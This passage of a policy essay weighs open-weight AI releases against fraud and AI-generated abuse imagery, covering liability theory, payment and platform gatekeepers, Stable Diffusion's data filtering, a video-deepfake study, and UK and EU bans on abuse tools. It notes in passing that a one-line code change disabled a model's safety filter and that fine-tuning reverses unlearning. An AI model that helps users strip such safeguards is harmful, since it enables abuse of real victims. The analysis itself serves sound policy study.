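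Meta removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages in the GatherOne investigation, and in early 2025 it shared more than 3,800 addresses of undressing services with other technology companies, according to The Next Web (2026). But it also earns money from every advertisement it misses. Its sales in China came to $18.4 billion in 2024, 11 percent of its revenue, though undressing apps can account for only a tiny part of that. Voluntary enforcement has been weak, but much of the weakness looks cheap to fix, and a legal duty backed by large fines might still work.

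Even a strictly enforced duty might achieve less than its supporters hope. Chad Steel, who led the George Mason survey, told reporters that many teenagers already know how to reach these services through messaging apps or directly on the web, so controls in app stores and social networks may have limited effect. Payment companies could also restrict access, since some services charge between $20 and $80, according to CBS News. International Business Times UK reports that state attorneys general have asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing such payments. A service could avoid this by accepting cryptocurrency, but a 14-year-old may find that harder to use than paying by phone.

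### Shavell's four conditions

Use-based regulation includes both punishment after harm and duties that apply before it. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a person who causes harm must pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to take care. Under regulation, the state tells people in advance what precautions to take. Shavell named four conditions that determine which works better:

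- Knowledge: liability works better if the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, because they can choose their own precautions.
- Ability to pay: liability works badly if the harm could exceed what the person responsible owns.
- Chance of escaping suit: liability works badly if victims often cannot identify the person responsible, prove the case or afford to bring it.
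- Administrative cost: liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

Catastrophes fail the condition that the developer can pay for the harm. Suppose a developer has $500 million in assets, and releasing its model creates a 1 percent chance of a $300 billion disaster. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $5 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $50 million on tests and safeguards that would remove the risk, even though they would prevent $60 of expected harm for every dollar spent. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but hardly any insurer could cover losses of that size.

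People who cause diffuse harms more often escape suit. A fraudster who steals $40,000 at a time and has to repay it in one case out of 100 expects to pay back an average of $400 per theft. Many victims don't find it worthwhile to sue, because a lawyer would charge more than they lost.

Undressing services show how hard it can be to find someone to sue. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company, over advertisements for a group of apps called CrushAI. Indicator reports that Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded Meta's reviews. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) then identified two more companies, one in Hong Kong and one in mainland China, that appeared to be linked to the apps. A teenager whose face appears in one of the pictures has only that picture to work from, without Meta's lawyers or advertising records.

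A victim could try to sue the developer of the open model instead, since the developer is easy to find and may be rich. But the victim would usually have to show which model made the picture and persuade a court that publishing the weights caused the harm, even though a stranger committed the crime, and few victims could do either.

Both failures are reasons to regulate before harm occurs, but to regulate different companies. The developer may be the only company able to prevent a catastrophe. With diffuse harms, banks, app stores and advertising platforms are easy to identify, can afford to pay, and see more of the offence than the developer does. They are also far fewer than the offenders, which keeps administrative costs down. Legal scholars call such companies gatekeepers because they can prevent misconduct by refusing their services. Shavell's conditions therefore do not support withholding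 weights because of a diffuse harm if a gatekeeper could prevent most of it.

### Fraud and the payment system

Nearly every large fraud passes through at least one gatekeeper, because the money has to move. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it each pay half. The receiving firm's share is important because that firm let the fraudster use an account.

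Reimbursement also gives banks a reason to spend more on prevention. Suppose a bank could spend £2 million on checks that would stop £5 million of fraud against its customers. If the customers bear their own losses, the bank gains little except goodwill. If the bank must repay half, the checks save it £2.5 million, which is more than they cost.

The scheme has clearly helped victims. The Payment Systems Regulator, which designed it, reported that in the first three months firms returned 86 percent of the money lost in eligible cases. The effect on fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, recorded £257.5 million in losses to this type of fraud in the first half of 2025, 12 percent more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Fraudsters may have switched to fewer, larger thefts, or losses might have risen more without the scheme.

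The scheme does not cover international transfers, or money that victims first move to their own cryptocurrency account and then send to the fraudster. This gap is serious because investment scams, which often use cryptocurrency, accounted for most of the AI-related losses Americans reported for 2025. American victims have even less protection. US banks must generally refund transfers that a customer did not authorise, but not transfers that a customer was tricked into making.

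Telephone companies can block fraud earlier. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary election. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more carefully. Although these calls did not seek money, a gang that clones a grandchild's voice to commit fraud needs the same kind of telephone service.

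Advertising platforms could stop some investment scams before a victim speaks to the fraudster. A Reuters reporter submitted obvious scam advertisements to several small agencies that work with Meta's Chinese resellers, and the agencies approved them, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. One agency had links to GatherOne. A single duty to check advertisers could reduce both fraud and abuse imagery.

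These measures do not depend on how the fraudster wrote the message or made the voice, so a regulator does not need to estimate the marginal risk of any model. They also protect people from fraud committed without AI. A measure that prevented a tenth of the cyber-enabled fraud that Americans reported in 2025 would save about $1.8 billion, twice the losses in all complaints that mentioned AI. Withholding every open model could save at most the AI-related losses that came from open models, and only if no fraudster found a substitute.

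Fraudsters will adapt to better controls. Some already coach victims to lie when their bank asks about a transfer, and an AI agent could coach thousands at once. Holding transfers also inconveniences honest customers, such as a family trying to complete a house purchase. If AI made fraud so convincing that banks had to delay most payments, the case for restricting the models themselves would be much stronger. No evidence so far suggests that this has happened.

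### Images made on a private computer

Abuse imagery may never reach an intermediary that could detect or block it. Suppose an offender downloads an image model and an adapter, makes sexual images of a neighbour's child from holiday photographs, and keeps them on an encrypted drive. No platform receives the images and no bank handles a payment. A law can make it a crime to create or possess them, but police will probably learn of the crime only if they search the computer for another reason.

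To find such images directly, a government would have to inspect what people keep on their own devices. Apple proposed a limited version of this in August 2021, in which iPhones would check photos against a list of known CSAM before uploading them to Apple's storage service. Critics warned that governments could extend the list to other material, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. The scan would not have found the neighbour's images, because they are new and would never leave the offender's computer.

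Private use is a difficult case for advocates of use-based regulation, because many of them defend open weights partly on the grounds that people can use them without a company or government watching. The more strictly a government enforces rules on private use, the more of that privacy it takes away. Toner similarly thinks that attempts to keep dangerous models from spreading would become more invasive and less effective as more people had to be monitored. Her criticism applies just as well to policing what people do with models they already have.

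Some victims never learn that private images of them exist, and supporters might argue that such images therefore do less harm. But a survivor such as Olivia knows that people are making new images of her even if she never sees them, and parents who learned what the neighbour had done would hardly accept that nothing had happened to their child. Offenders also share many of these images, and removal then rarely reaches every copy.

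The offender in this example dealt with others only when downloading the model and the adapter. Other measures are plainly insufficient here and the harm is grave, so Anderljung and Hazell's first two conditions hold. The third, that the restriction can be well targeted, holds for the adapter but not for the general model, which many other people use lawfully. If the offender had trained the adapter at home, a ban on sharing such files would not have helped.

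### Adaptation and who pays for it

Adaptation is broader than regulation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. The paper distinguishes three kinds of adaptation, using the example of phishing aimed at a company's secrets. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example by hiding employees' contact details. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for example by limiting how many employees can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after the attack succeeds, for example by keeping false documents on the company's servers so that a thief cannot tell which secrets are real.

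They argue that adaptation will become more necessary as AI becomes cheaper. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, the price would be about $46,000 after four years and $4,600 after six. A government that wanted to keep a given capability from spreading would have to supervise a few companies at first, and eventually private individuals.

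Toner argues that a government can track the most capable models of the day by watching the few organisations that can afford to train them, but that the same trend will make a fixed capability hard to contain. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster one year may run on a good laptop a couple of years later. Writing fluent phishing messages and making fake nudes are fixed capabilities too, and they need far less computing power than the attacks she is concerned with. On her reasoning, withholding weights will stop working soonest against diffuse harms.

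Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as a way to keep models open. Without it, they write, the main ways to avoid unacceptable harm from open models involve restricting openness. They recommend adaptation as a complement to measures applied to the models themselves.

The main objection is that adaptation can leave the burden on victims and people who fear becoming victims. If 60 million older Americans each spent an hour a year checking suspicious calls, and their time were worth $15 an hour, the cost would be $900 million a year. That is slightly more than the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, and no fraud statistic would include it. Similarly, a girl who adapts to fake nudes by deleting every photograph of herself from the internet gives up something her classmates still enjoy.

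Adaptation need not work this way. Bernardi and colleagues cite the fall in collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain. They credit part of the fall in deaths to speed limits, which put a burden on drivers, although pedestrians also became more careful. British reimbursement also puts much of the cost of fraud on payment firms, although the firms may pass some of it on to customers through higher charges. Bernardi and colleagues allow that compensation could leave someone better off financially than before the harm. This is plausible for a pensioner whose bank returns the money within a week, but not for most victims of abuse imagery, because no payment removes the pictures or makes strangers forget them.

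Adaptation also takes time, so Toner wants society to use the "adaptation buffer", the period before a new capability spreads. She would lengthen it with better forecasts and limited delays to open releases, but warns that it may still be too short. For fake nudes made from a single photograph, the buffer has ended. It may still exist for abilities that only closed models have, such as better video, but the Internet Watch Foundation's estimate suggests that it lasts only several months. In that time, platforms could train detectors on the new model's output and police could learn to recognise it. This would help once offenders began sharing videos, but it would not stop someone from using a child's photographs to make them at home.

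## Conditions on release that stop short of withholding

Withholding weights fails the necessity step of the proportionality test if a milder condition on release would protect people nearly as well. A developer can filter the training data, gate or stage the release, or watermark the model's output, and hosting sites can moderate what people upload.

These measures matter most for abuse images made on a private computer, because the developer and the hosting site may be the only parties able to obstruct the offender. The history of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, shows that the timing of their actions matters a great deal.

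### Stable Diffusion from 2022 to 2024

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter that blocked explicit pictures. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, conclude that none of these measures was a substantial barrier to misuse. Nobody could enforce the terms against someone running the model at home, and users could switch off the filter by changing one line of code. The company had also run a beta test, but it did not report checking whether testers could make intimate images of real people.

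The next month, researchers published DreamBooth, a technique for teaching an image model what one person looks like from three to five photographs. Volunteers built simple interfaces and shared versions of image models trained on pornography. Early abuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but offenders could now target anyone who had a few pictures online.

In November 2022 Stability AI removed sexually explicit ("NSFW") images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not contain both children and explicit content, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model trained on clothed children and naked adults may be able to produce a naked child.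 Removing either kind of image makes this harder.

Many users accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models. Mostaque replied that people could train explicit content back into the model. Creative Bloq quoted a user reassuring others that they would soon be able to generate their favourite celebrity naked. Users had another reason to dislike version 2.0, which was worse at imitating celebrities and particular artists. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, attributes this to a change in how the software encoded data rather than to filtering. About two weeks later, Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 because it had also removed many ordinary pictures of people.

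The company appears to have resumed training on explicit images for its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023, though it did not describe this part of the data. Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations by counting the modified versions of each that users had shared on the repository Civitai. The last column below is calculated from their counts and ratios.

| Generation | Explicit images in training data | Explicit models on Civitai | Explicit models per ordinary model | Ordinary models, calculated |
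|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Users shared about 200 times fewer explicit models based on version 2 than on version 1, but they also shared about 80 times fewer ordinary ones, so much of the difference reflects version 2's general unpopularity. The ratio of explicit to ordinary models, which adjusts for this, fell by about 60 percent. That is still a large drop, though Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may explain some of it.

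The counts do not show that filtering version 2 reduced total abuse. Anyone who wanted explicit pictures could keep using version 1, which was free and already on their computer. Filtering would probably have prevented much more abuse if Stability AI had applied it to the first release, when offenders had no comparable open model to use instead.

The early versions were trained on LAION-5B, a public index of more than 5 billion online images and their captions. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the index included known CSAM. According to 404 Media (2024), the researchers found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the index, took it offline and published a cleaned version eight months later.

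Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download. But version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Days earlier, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public.

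People had been downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 for almost two years before it was removed. A copy appeared on Hugging Face under another account, and Civitai still listed tens of thousands of models derived from version 1. The removal may have kept some newcomers from finding version 1.5, but it did not affect those who already had it.

### The study of video deepfakes

Kamachee and colleagues examined whether the same thing was happening with video. They listed every general-purpose video model released on Hugging Face since 2024 that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and grouped them into ten families. They could not safely or legally search for abuse videos, so they measured how often people used each family for explicit material in general and assumed that non-consensual use followed the same pattern.

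The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups and chose the few that reported numbers of search results: six Reddit forums, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai models. They divided each model family's share of the explicit results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means that people used the family disproportionately for explicit material. On Reddit, Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08 percent of the explicit results and 15.79 percent of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54.

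| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The other six families (SeedVR2, CogVideoX, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera, Cosmos and Mochi 1) scored below 1 on every available measure. The paper describes all four families in the table as disproportionately used for explicit content, but only Wan exceeds 1 throughout. LTX-Video qualifies because of a single measure and hardly appeared in the explicit Reddit forums. On Civitai, Wan dominated both kinds of video, accounting for about 91 percent of the ordinary ones and 94 percent of the explicit ones.

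For comparison, the researchers applied the Reddit method to Grok Imagine, a closed service that allowed explicit video, and found a ratio of 0.58 in November 2025, before the Grok scandal. The same comparison gives Wan a ratio of 1.39 instead of 2.54, and the researchers do not explain why. The finding that a few open models dominate explicit video is more reliable than any of the exact ratios.

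The researchers then checked what precautions each of the ten developers had disclosed, and wrote to them all. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had filtered explicit data and tested for explicit output. Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence about filtering. The other eight developers reported no filtering, and none of the ten mentioned a staged release, training to suppress explicit output, or tests of whether users could restore it by fine-tuning. Five licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery, including the licence for Stable Video Diffusion, the model family with the largest share of explicit results on Reddit.

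Kamachee and colleagues conclude that companies foreseeably contribute to avoidable harm if they train realistic video models without effective filtering, omit later safeguards and publish the weights. The video data alone cannot show which of these choices matters most. Developers of the models most used for explicit material disclosed almost nothing about safeguards, but the same is true of most developers of the least used models. Wan is the model most used for this purpose, even though its developer, Alibaba, reported filtering. The evidence that filtering helps comes mainly from Stable Diffusion and from laboratory research.

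The paper still recommends safeguards rather than a ban on powerful open models, on the grounds that such models spread power more widely, support safety research and are probably inevitable. It also rejects the argument that one company's precautions are pointless once another has released an unsafe model, because many people who make fake nudes are unskilled teenagers who may give up when the easiest tools disappear. The paper compares this with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find copies.

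The piracy figures are good evidence that small obstacles change what casual users do. They are weaker evidence about committed offenders, who have no lawful substitute to buy and may search for as long as it takes. This limitation is serious if those offenders make most of the worst material, but it also weakens the case for withholding, since they are the people most likely to find another model.

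Governments can require safeguards without forbidding a release. Since April 2025, Arkansas has allowed its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards against such use. Open-weight developers would want to know whether a filter that users can switch off counts as a reasonable safeguard.

### Filtering training data

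A developer can filter training data with a classifier, a program that scores each image for explicit content, and discard images above a chosen score. Suppose a dataset has 5 billion images, 150 million of them explicit, and the classifier catches 99 percent of these but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The filter would miss 1.5 million explicit images and discard 97 million harmless ones. A stricter setting would remove more of both. Stability AI faced this tradeoff when it loosened the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

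Unlike a refusal or an output filter, filtering the training data keeps the model from properly learning the unwanted ability. An offender has to collect suitable images and train the model on them, which takes more effort than deleting a line of code. The protection weakens once one skilled person does this and shares the altered model or an adapter for others to download, so filtering works best if hosting sites also remove such files.

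Developers can instead try to suppress an ability after training, which is called unlearning. Bengio and colleagues report that people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples. Kamachee and colleagues cite a newer method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit content while still letting the model learn from harmless images. If that result holds outside the laboratory, developers could protect a model without repeating its original training, the most expensive part of building it.

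Filtering training data suits abuse imagery because a picture's content usually shows whether it is explicit. A language model used for a romance scam, by contrast, has to write affectionate messages, remember the victim's interests and, after some weeks, ask for help with a hospital bill. It can learn these skills from novels, ordinary correspondence and advice columns, so a developer could delete every known scam message and barely reduce the model's usefulness to a fraudster. The deletion might even make the model worse at warning potential victims. Voice cloning presents a similar problem, because a model that can imitate any voice does not need recordings of the victim's grandchild in its training data.

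The same difference weakens the case for withholding a general image model more than the case for withholding a language model, at least at the necessity step. A government worried about abuse images can require filtering before it considers withholding the model. It has no comparable way to change a language model to prevent fraud, so it would have to rely on banks, telephone companies and other intermediaries.

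Filtering also burdens lawful users. Some adults make explicit pictures of themselves or of invented people, and illustrators and doctors may need accurate anatomy. They can fine-tune a filtered model to do this, but offenders can fine-tune it too. Kamachee and colleagues accept that the abilities needed for consensual and non-consensual images are identical or very similar. Filtering explicit material therefore also restricts lawful expression, though much less than withholding the model from everybody.

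### Gated and staged releases

In a gated release, people must usually identify themselves and accept terms before they can download the weights. This is a real obstacle for a teenager acting on impulse, who may not want to give their name. It could also discourage some fraudsters, though those who open bank accounts with stolen documents can probably use the same methods to get access. Terms do very little without an identity check, as the user agreement for Stable Diffusion 1.0 showed.

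Gating becomes less secure as more people get through. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting the weights publicly. With 50 users, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.5 percent. With 10,000 users it is 63 percent:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

Gating is reasonable for a model that only a few laboratories need, such as one for detecting abuse images. For a popular image generator, it will probably only delay public access, although the delay could give hosting sites time to prepare.

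Staged release uses a delay more deliberately. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions. A developer can also start with a hosted service, record how people misuse it, correct the model and publish the weights later. Kamachee and colleagues suggest a beta test, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The fine-tuning service is particularly useful because fine-tuned versions cause much of the abuse, and the developer could see what people try to add.

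Staged release could reduce both fraud and abuse imagery if the developer looks for them during the trial and is willing to change its plans. As far as its public reports show, Stability AI did not look for them during its 2022 beta test. Offenders on dark web forums avoid hosted services because a company might keep records, so a trial will reveal what careless users do but miss the most determined ones. Testers can partly make up for this by fine-tuning the model themselves to see how easily it produces abuse material or convincing scams.

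Small companies and university groups may not be able to afford to run a service for months. A rule that required staged release for every model could leave only large companies able to publish. A regulator could limit the requirement to models that realistically depict people, or let small developers use a shared testing service.

### Watermarks

A watermark on an AI-generated file can be noticeable to people, such as a spoken announcement, or a faint pattern that only a detector can find. When Microsoft released its speech model VibeVoice in 2025, each audio file the model generated carried both, according to The Decoder.

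Watermarks can reduce harms that depend on deception. A telephone company could scan a call for a watermark and warn a grandparent that the caller's voice is synthetic. Police could set watermarked images aside and look first for children who may be in danger. A wrongly accused person could show that a recording was fake.

These uses work only if the watermark survives. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove, damage or forge watermarks with fairly simple processing. The problem is worse with open models, whose users can switch the watermark off. Suppose half of all scammers using cloned voices remove the watermark. A detector would stop many of the others, but a grandparent who came to trust calls without a warning would be more exposed to the scammers who removed it. An abuser could also put a false watermark on a genuine recording to discredit it.

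Even a perfect watermark would do little for most victims of fake nudes. The classmates who share such a picture often know it is fake, and a label does not stop them from humiliating the girl pictured. Watermarks are a partial remedy for fraud and impersonation, but they can't replace filtering or removal for abuse imagery.

### Moderation by hosting sites

Sites that host models can reject uploads, remove files after complaints and hide models from search results. These measures are best suited to models specialised for abuse, because a site can remove an adapter made to undress a named person in images while leaving the general model it modifies available. Sites can also act after release, when the developer no longer controls the weights.

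Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that the ban was a major blow to people who made such material. The ban also shows that a site may act when a payment company threatens its income. But users re-uploaded more than 5,000 copies to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

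The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face in May 2026 for seven terms that people often use for models designed to make abuse imagery, and found more than 29,000 results. A moderator would have to check each one, because the terms included ordinary words such as "realistic" that could also match other models. At five minutes each, this would take about 2,400 hours, a little over a year's work for one person. Large hosting sites could afford that, at least for models that people can find with a simple search.

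Sites could also share the hashes of files they have removed, so that a model banned on one site could not reappear unchanged on another. An uploader can defeat exact matching by altering the file slightly, but this takes more knowledge than copying it. Moderators would still miss models with innocent names, and they have no influence over dark web forums. They also can't do much about fraud, because a fraudster can use a general language model that no site has reason to remove.

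### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice's main speech model, which could turn a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. On 5 September, the company announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Because it did not specify whether this meant fraud, impersonation or something else, the case is poor evidence of how much harm the model did. But it does show that a large developer will withdraw a model over misuse that it does not describe as catastrophic.

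The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft removed the code that generated speech, but its *VibeVoice-1.5B* still offered the smaller version's weights for download in August 2026. Microsoft took down the larger version, but somebody had already saved it, and *vibevoice-models*, a collection of copies, dates the upload to 4 September, the day before the announcement. The collection also points users to a replacement for the missing code.

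In August 2026 the larger version of VibeVoice was still available on Hugging Face from an account that did not belong to Microsoft, with instructions for cloning a voice from a recording. The page prohibits impersonating anyone without their recorded consent, but a fraudster will ignore this. It also lists request logging as a safeguard, but Microsoft cannot rely on this when people run the model on their own computers. Microsoft lost control of the model within eleven days, compared with almost two years for the developer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so acting quickly after a release cannot replace setting conditions beforehand.

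Microsoft took a more promising approach that December, when it released a smaller VibeVoice model for real-time speech. Microsoft (2025) explains that the model came with voices in a ready-made format, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and that anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. The company published the weights but restricted the feature most useful for impersonation. Until outsiders find a way to add their own voices, which they may, the model is of little use to a fraudster who needs to sound like a particular grandchild. The restriction takes almost nothing away from someone building a program that reads aloud to blind people.

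## Laws that ban models made for abuse

Microsoft chose to restrict voice cloning in its newer VibeVoice model, but several legislatures no longer leave such choices to developers when the harm is abuse imagery. Britain, the European Union and some American states have banned certain AI tools for producing it. None of these bans requires a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and a tool aimed at one victim can be enough to trigger a ban. The legislators did not accept that only a catastrophe justifies stopping someone from publishing a model, but most of them targeted tools made for abuse and tried not to restrict general models.

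### The British offences

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). It contains two offences that can apply to model weights. The more serious one concerns images of child sexual abuse (CSA). It forbids making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating such images or helping someone create them, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can apply to a model adapter as well as a website.

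Because possession alone is an offense, police who find such an adapter on a seized computer could charge its owner even if they find no images. This helps a little with offenders who work in private, though police still need a reason to search the computer.

The offence does not separately require intention. Prosecutors must show what use the thing was for, but anyone who only possessed or supplied it has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. By contrast, another new offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which covers people who run or moderate online services to facilitate child sexual abuse, requires intention and carries a sentence of up to ten years.

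Under this wording, Stable Diffusion 1.5 is very unlikely to count as a CSA image generator, although it can produce such images, because its developers made it to illustrate almost anything. An offender who trains an adapter for it on the recordings of Olivia's abuse would commit the offence, because the adapter is made for the forbidden use. People who download that adapter knowing what it is would also commit the offence.

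The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", which are fake intimate images of adults. This offence took effect on 29 June and carries a maximum sentence of three years, but it does not cover possession alone. In August, the official text still listed the more serious child sexual abuse (CSA) offence as not in force, although the law firm Kingsley Napley had given 29 June as the Act's start date.

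For this offence, it is enough that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use, even if the defendant claims another purpose. Someone who sells an undressing app as a fashion tool could therefore be guilty if its advertisements show women losing their clothes.

Consent matters only to the defence, which requires defendants to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. A company that offers a tool for couples who want erotic pictures of themselves can check each person's identity and consent if it runs the tool as a website, but not if it publishes the weights. A court might accept a training-data filter as a reasonable step, but it might also decide that keeping the weights private was a reasonable step the company failed to take.

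Both offences exempt internet services that host a user's upload without knowing what it is, provided they remove it promptly once they find out. A repository that left an undressing model online for months after repeated complaints would probably lose this protection. However, the exemption gives a site little reason to search its own files, since a site that doesn't search is less likely to learn of anything it would have to remove.

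### The defence for authorised testing

British law already made it a crime to create sexual images of children, even to test a model's safeguards. In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the speaker presenting the government's amendments said developers and public safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested whether models could produce such images.

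The government responded with a defence for authorised testers. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence would cover CSAM, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess CSA image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do.

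This defence makes several milder conditions on release more practical. A developer that filters its training data cannot be sure the filter worked if nobody may lawfully test the result. The benefit will be smaller if ministers authorise only large companies and established charities, because university groups and small firms also publish image models. The defence permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that does not care what its model can do may not apply for authorisation.

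### The European ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. They have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It does not require an identifiable victim, but it allows defences under national law.

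A new paragraph, (1a), limits both prohibitions. Companies may not place a system on the EU market or put it into service if producing the forbidden material is its intended purpose. They may not do so with any other system either, if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can get it without "significant technical modification".
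- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse that people observe or report.

An undressing app is banned for its purpose alone. A general image editor could be banned under the three conditions in the list. An editor would be hard to defend if it had no safeguards and complied with a plain request to undress someone, as most of the editors Bouchaud and Semenzin tested did, even if its developer advertised it only for holiday photographs.

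Paragraph (1b) allows ordinary editing of intimate pictures of adults. A system does not break the ban if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown. A photographer can therefore use AI to correct the lighting in a nude portrait. The paragraph does not apply to CSAM.

The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate does not break this ban. The Act does apply to the company that supplied the app, but any case against the teenager has to rest on national criminal law.

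The people responsible for these rules describe them differently. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said that the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself (Attack of the Fanboy, *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, 2026). Berdaï's description fits the rule on intended purpose. The three conditions for other systems are closer to Lagodinsky's description, because they can forbid a system because of its training and capabilities even if nobody meant it for abuse.

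The ban also deliberately goes beyond rules about use. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for the issue, said that removing content after the harm is done is far from enough, according to the Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Her argument is strong for images that spread faster than platforms can remove them. It is less useful for deciding which tools a legislature should ban, since banning a general model would also be a loss for people who use it for other purposes.

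### General-purpose weights under the European ban

It is unclear whether publishing general-purpose weights can break the ban, because the ban applies to AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A file of weights alone is therefore probably not a system. A developer who publishes the weights with a program that lets users upload a photograph and type a request comes much closer to supplying one.

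Developers cannot avoid the ban by using an open-source licence, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones. Some may still fall outside it, because the Act treats a system as placed on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Alibaba would struggle to deny that its free video models serve its business, but a hobbyist who uploads an adapter under a pseudonym could more easily deny any commercial activity. The ban might therefore apply more readily to a company's general model than to an individual's adapter specialised for abuse, although the case for restricting the adapter is far stronger.

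If weights do count as a system, much will depend on the phrase "significant technical modification", which the Regulation's new definitions do not explain. It would be strange to apply it to the one-line change that switched off Stable Diffusion 1.0's filter. Training an adapter on photographs of a person more plausibly counts, even though it can be quick, because the user has to collect the pictures and change how the model behaves. Downloading an adapter that somebody else trained falls in between, because it takes no skill but the model's developer did not supply the part that makes the abuse possible.

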